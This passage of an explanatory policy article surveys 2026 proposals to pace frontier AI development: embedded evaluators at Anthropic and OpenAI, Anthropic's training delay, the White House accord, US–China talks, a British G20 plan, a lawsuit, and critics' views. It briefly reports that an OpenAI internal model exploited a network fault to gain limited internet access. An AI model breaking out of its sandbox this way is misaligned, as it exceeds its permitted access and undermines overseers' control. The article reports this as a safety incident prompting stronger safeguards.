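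In reply, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stop at the limit and still make the model more capable through that second stage. Each company would also decide for itself whether it had become good enough to go further, unless someone outside had the power to check.

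### What companies and governments have adopted

Embedded evaluators were the first of Amodei's ideas to take effect. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators had less access and more limited rights to publish. Johnson reports, however, that Anthropic had also embedded SecureBio and Accenture by the end of November.

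OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a lot if the report concerned a model that was about to go on sale.

The arrangement has already produced information that legislators can use. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But a company can stop giving access that is voluntary. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic decided not to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute,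 at about the time its chief executive was calling for more outside evaluation.

Anthropic has tried some of the other principles on itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, but can use it for safety and security work immediately. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers against misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 employees were moving to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved.

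Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that this delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. They are measuring different things, since six weeks could lose Anthropic its lead while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous system. Investors did not seem worried about the lead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened.

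In September, one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a fault in a network and got limited access to the internet. According to Lorica, the company paused some of its training while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI alone decided whether to pause and when to resume.

The US government's main contribution was another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny, and says the White House was considering whether to make them binding. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence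 Accord* that the accord has no legal force for now.

International steps have been smaller still. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting President Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it does nothing to slow AI development in either.

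On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" in a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham wants the international principles settled before Britain passes an AI law. This could be a mistake if the other countries are slow to agree, since Britain could give its own institute a right to examine models without waiting for them.

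#### The lawsuit

Some campaigners have gone to court rather than wait for governments to act. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

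A court order would bind the companies immediately, which neither the accord nor the evaluators can do. But the judge would have to decide which models the halt covers and what evidence should end it, without staff to run tests. The order would also not cover developers the non-profits had not sued. If executives' warnings become evidence against them, their lawyers may advise them to stop giving warnings.

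### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks Amodei is probably sincere but still shouldn't have this much influence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects most strongly to embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the examiners who work inside banks, but the government requires those examiners and backs the requirement with large fines. Karpf thinks evaluators without that backing will end up more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

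Pay is part of the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work alongside the company's staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the company or its investors pay the evaluator more, the evaluator is no longer independent.

Amodei concedes Karpf's main point in his second essay. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company that doesn't cooperate can endanger everyone. He wants the law to require embedded evaluators everywhere. That would add the compulsion that self-regulation lacks, but it wouldn't settle who pays. A compulsory levy on all developers would help here too.

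In October 2025, while he was the White House's AI chief, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that suited it. The charge is easier to believe of some principles than of others. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost its competitors more. But a waiting period mainly hurts the company with the best model, arguably Anthropic in November, because it can't use its advantage straight away. The principles would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*), so they shouldn't burden small firms much.

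Others think Amodei asks for too little. His strategy is a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier leads the others to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy also leads companies to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate". If even the best practices would fail with a superhuman system, getting every company to adopt them doesn't help much. Mowshowitz does agree with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further, and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause.

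In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of the coordinated slowdown Anthropic had earlier called for, partly because Elon Musk would never agree. Musk publicly supported Amodei's essay in September, as did Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. But supporting an essay requires little, and none of them has announced a waiting period.

### Losing ground to China

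The fear of losing ground to China affects every plan to slow down. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels. If American companies slowed down alone, Chinese ones would catch up before that time was up. The Chinese foreign ministry called his September essay "fearmongering", and according to White, China has no plans to slow down.

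In reply, Amodei proposes slowing China by other means, through stricter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, a ban on Chinese access to data centres abroad, and better protection against theft and distillation. Lifland and colleagues add that pacing American development would itself slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and fewer secrets worth stealing.

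Both replies have some merit. A country that partly follows the leader will slow when the leader does, but by less, so the gap would still shrink. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States could keep, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably essential. Export controls might give China a reason to sign one, or they might convince it that the United States only wants to stay ahead.

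There is a little hope that China will accept limits on AI. In September its minister of state security warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party, partly through cyberattacks. A government that fears its own AI systems may accept such limits for reasons unrelated to American requests. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also argues that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world. Relying on this would be unwise, but a law should still have a way to include China later.

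### Whether pacing replaces the original choice

Pacing looks like a compromise between a regulator and a pause. It avoids the worst drawbacks of a pause because development continues, and it gives governments more time than a regulator alone would.

The proposals include both slowing and stopping development. Under the AI Futures Project's options, requiring companies to use 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers would slow development, and requiring them to use all of it that way would stop development. Pachocki's limits would stop a company each time it reached one, until its monitoring improved. Amodei rejects an industry-wide pause but wants the government to be able to block training runs, which could add up to an undeclared pause.

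Pacing replaces a single decision by legislators about whether to stop the whole industry with repeated decisions about whether to let a particular company take the next step. Whoever makes these decisions must be willing to say no when the evidence is missing. Companies can't do this for each other, since agreements between competitors to slow down may break competition law, and Amodei admits that some kinds of coordination will need government support.

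Pacing also provides less time than it seems to. Lifland's estimate for the waiting period is about two months, and even California's modest law took a year, so a waiting period would be too short to build the agency that would enforce it. A stricter limit, such as the one that leaves only 5 per cent of computing power for training and other research, might provide enough time, but it would feel very much like a pause to developers.

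The United States has a chance to start building a safety regulator. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and say that AI will be a top priority. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill, and Stanton quotes one public policy scholar who expects him to veto anything Democrats pass. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, which would require many Republican votes.
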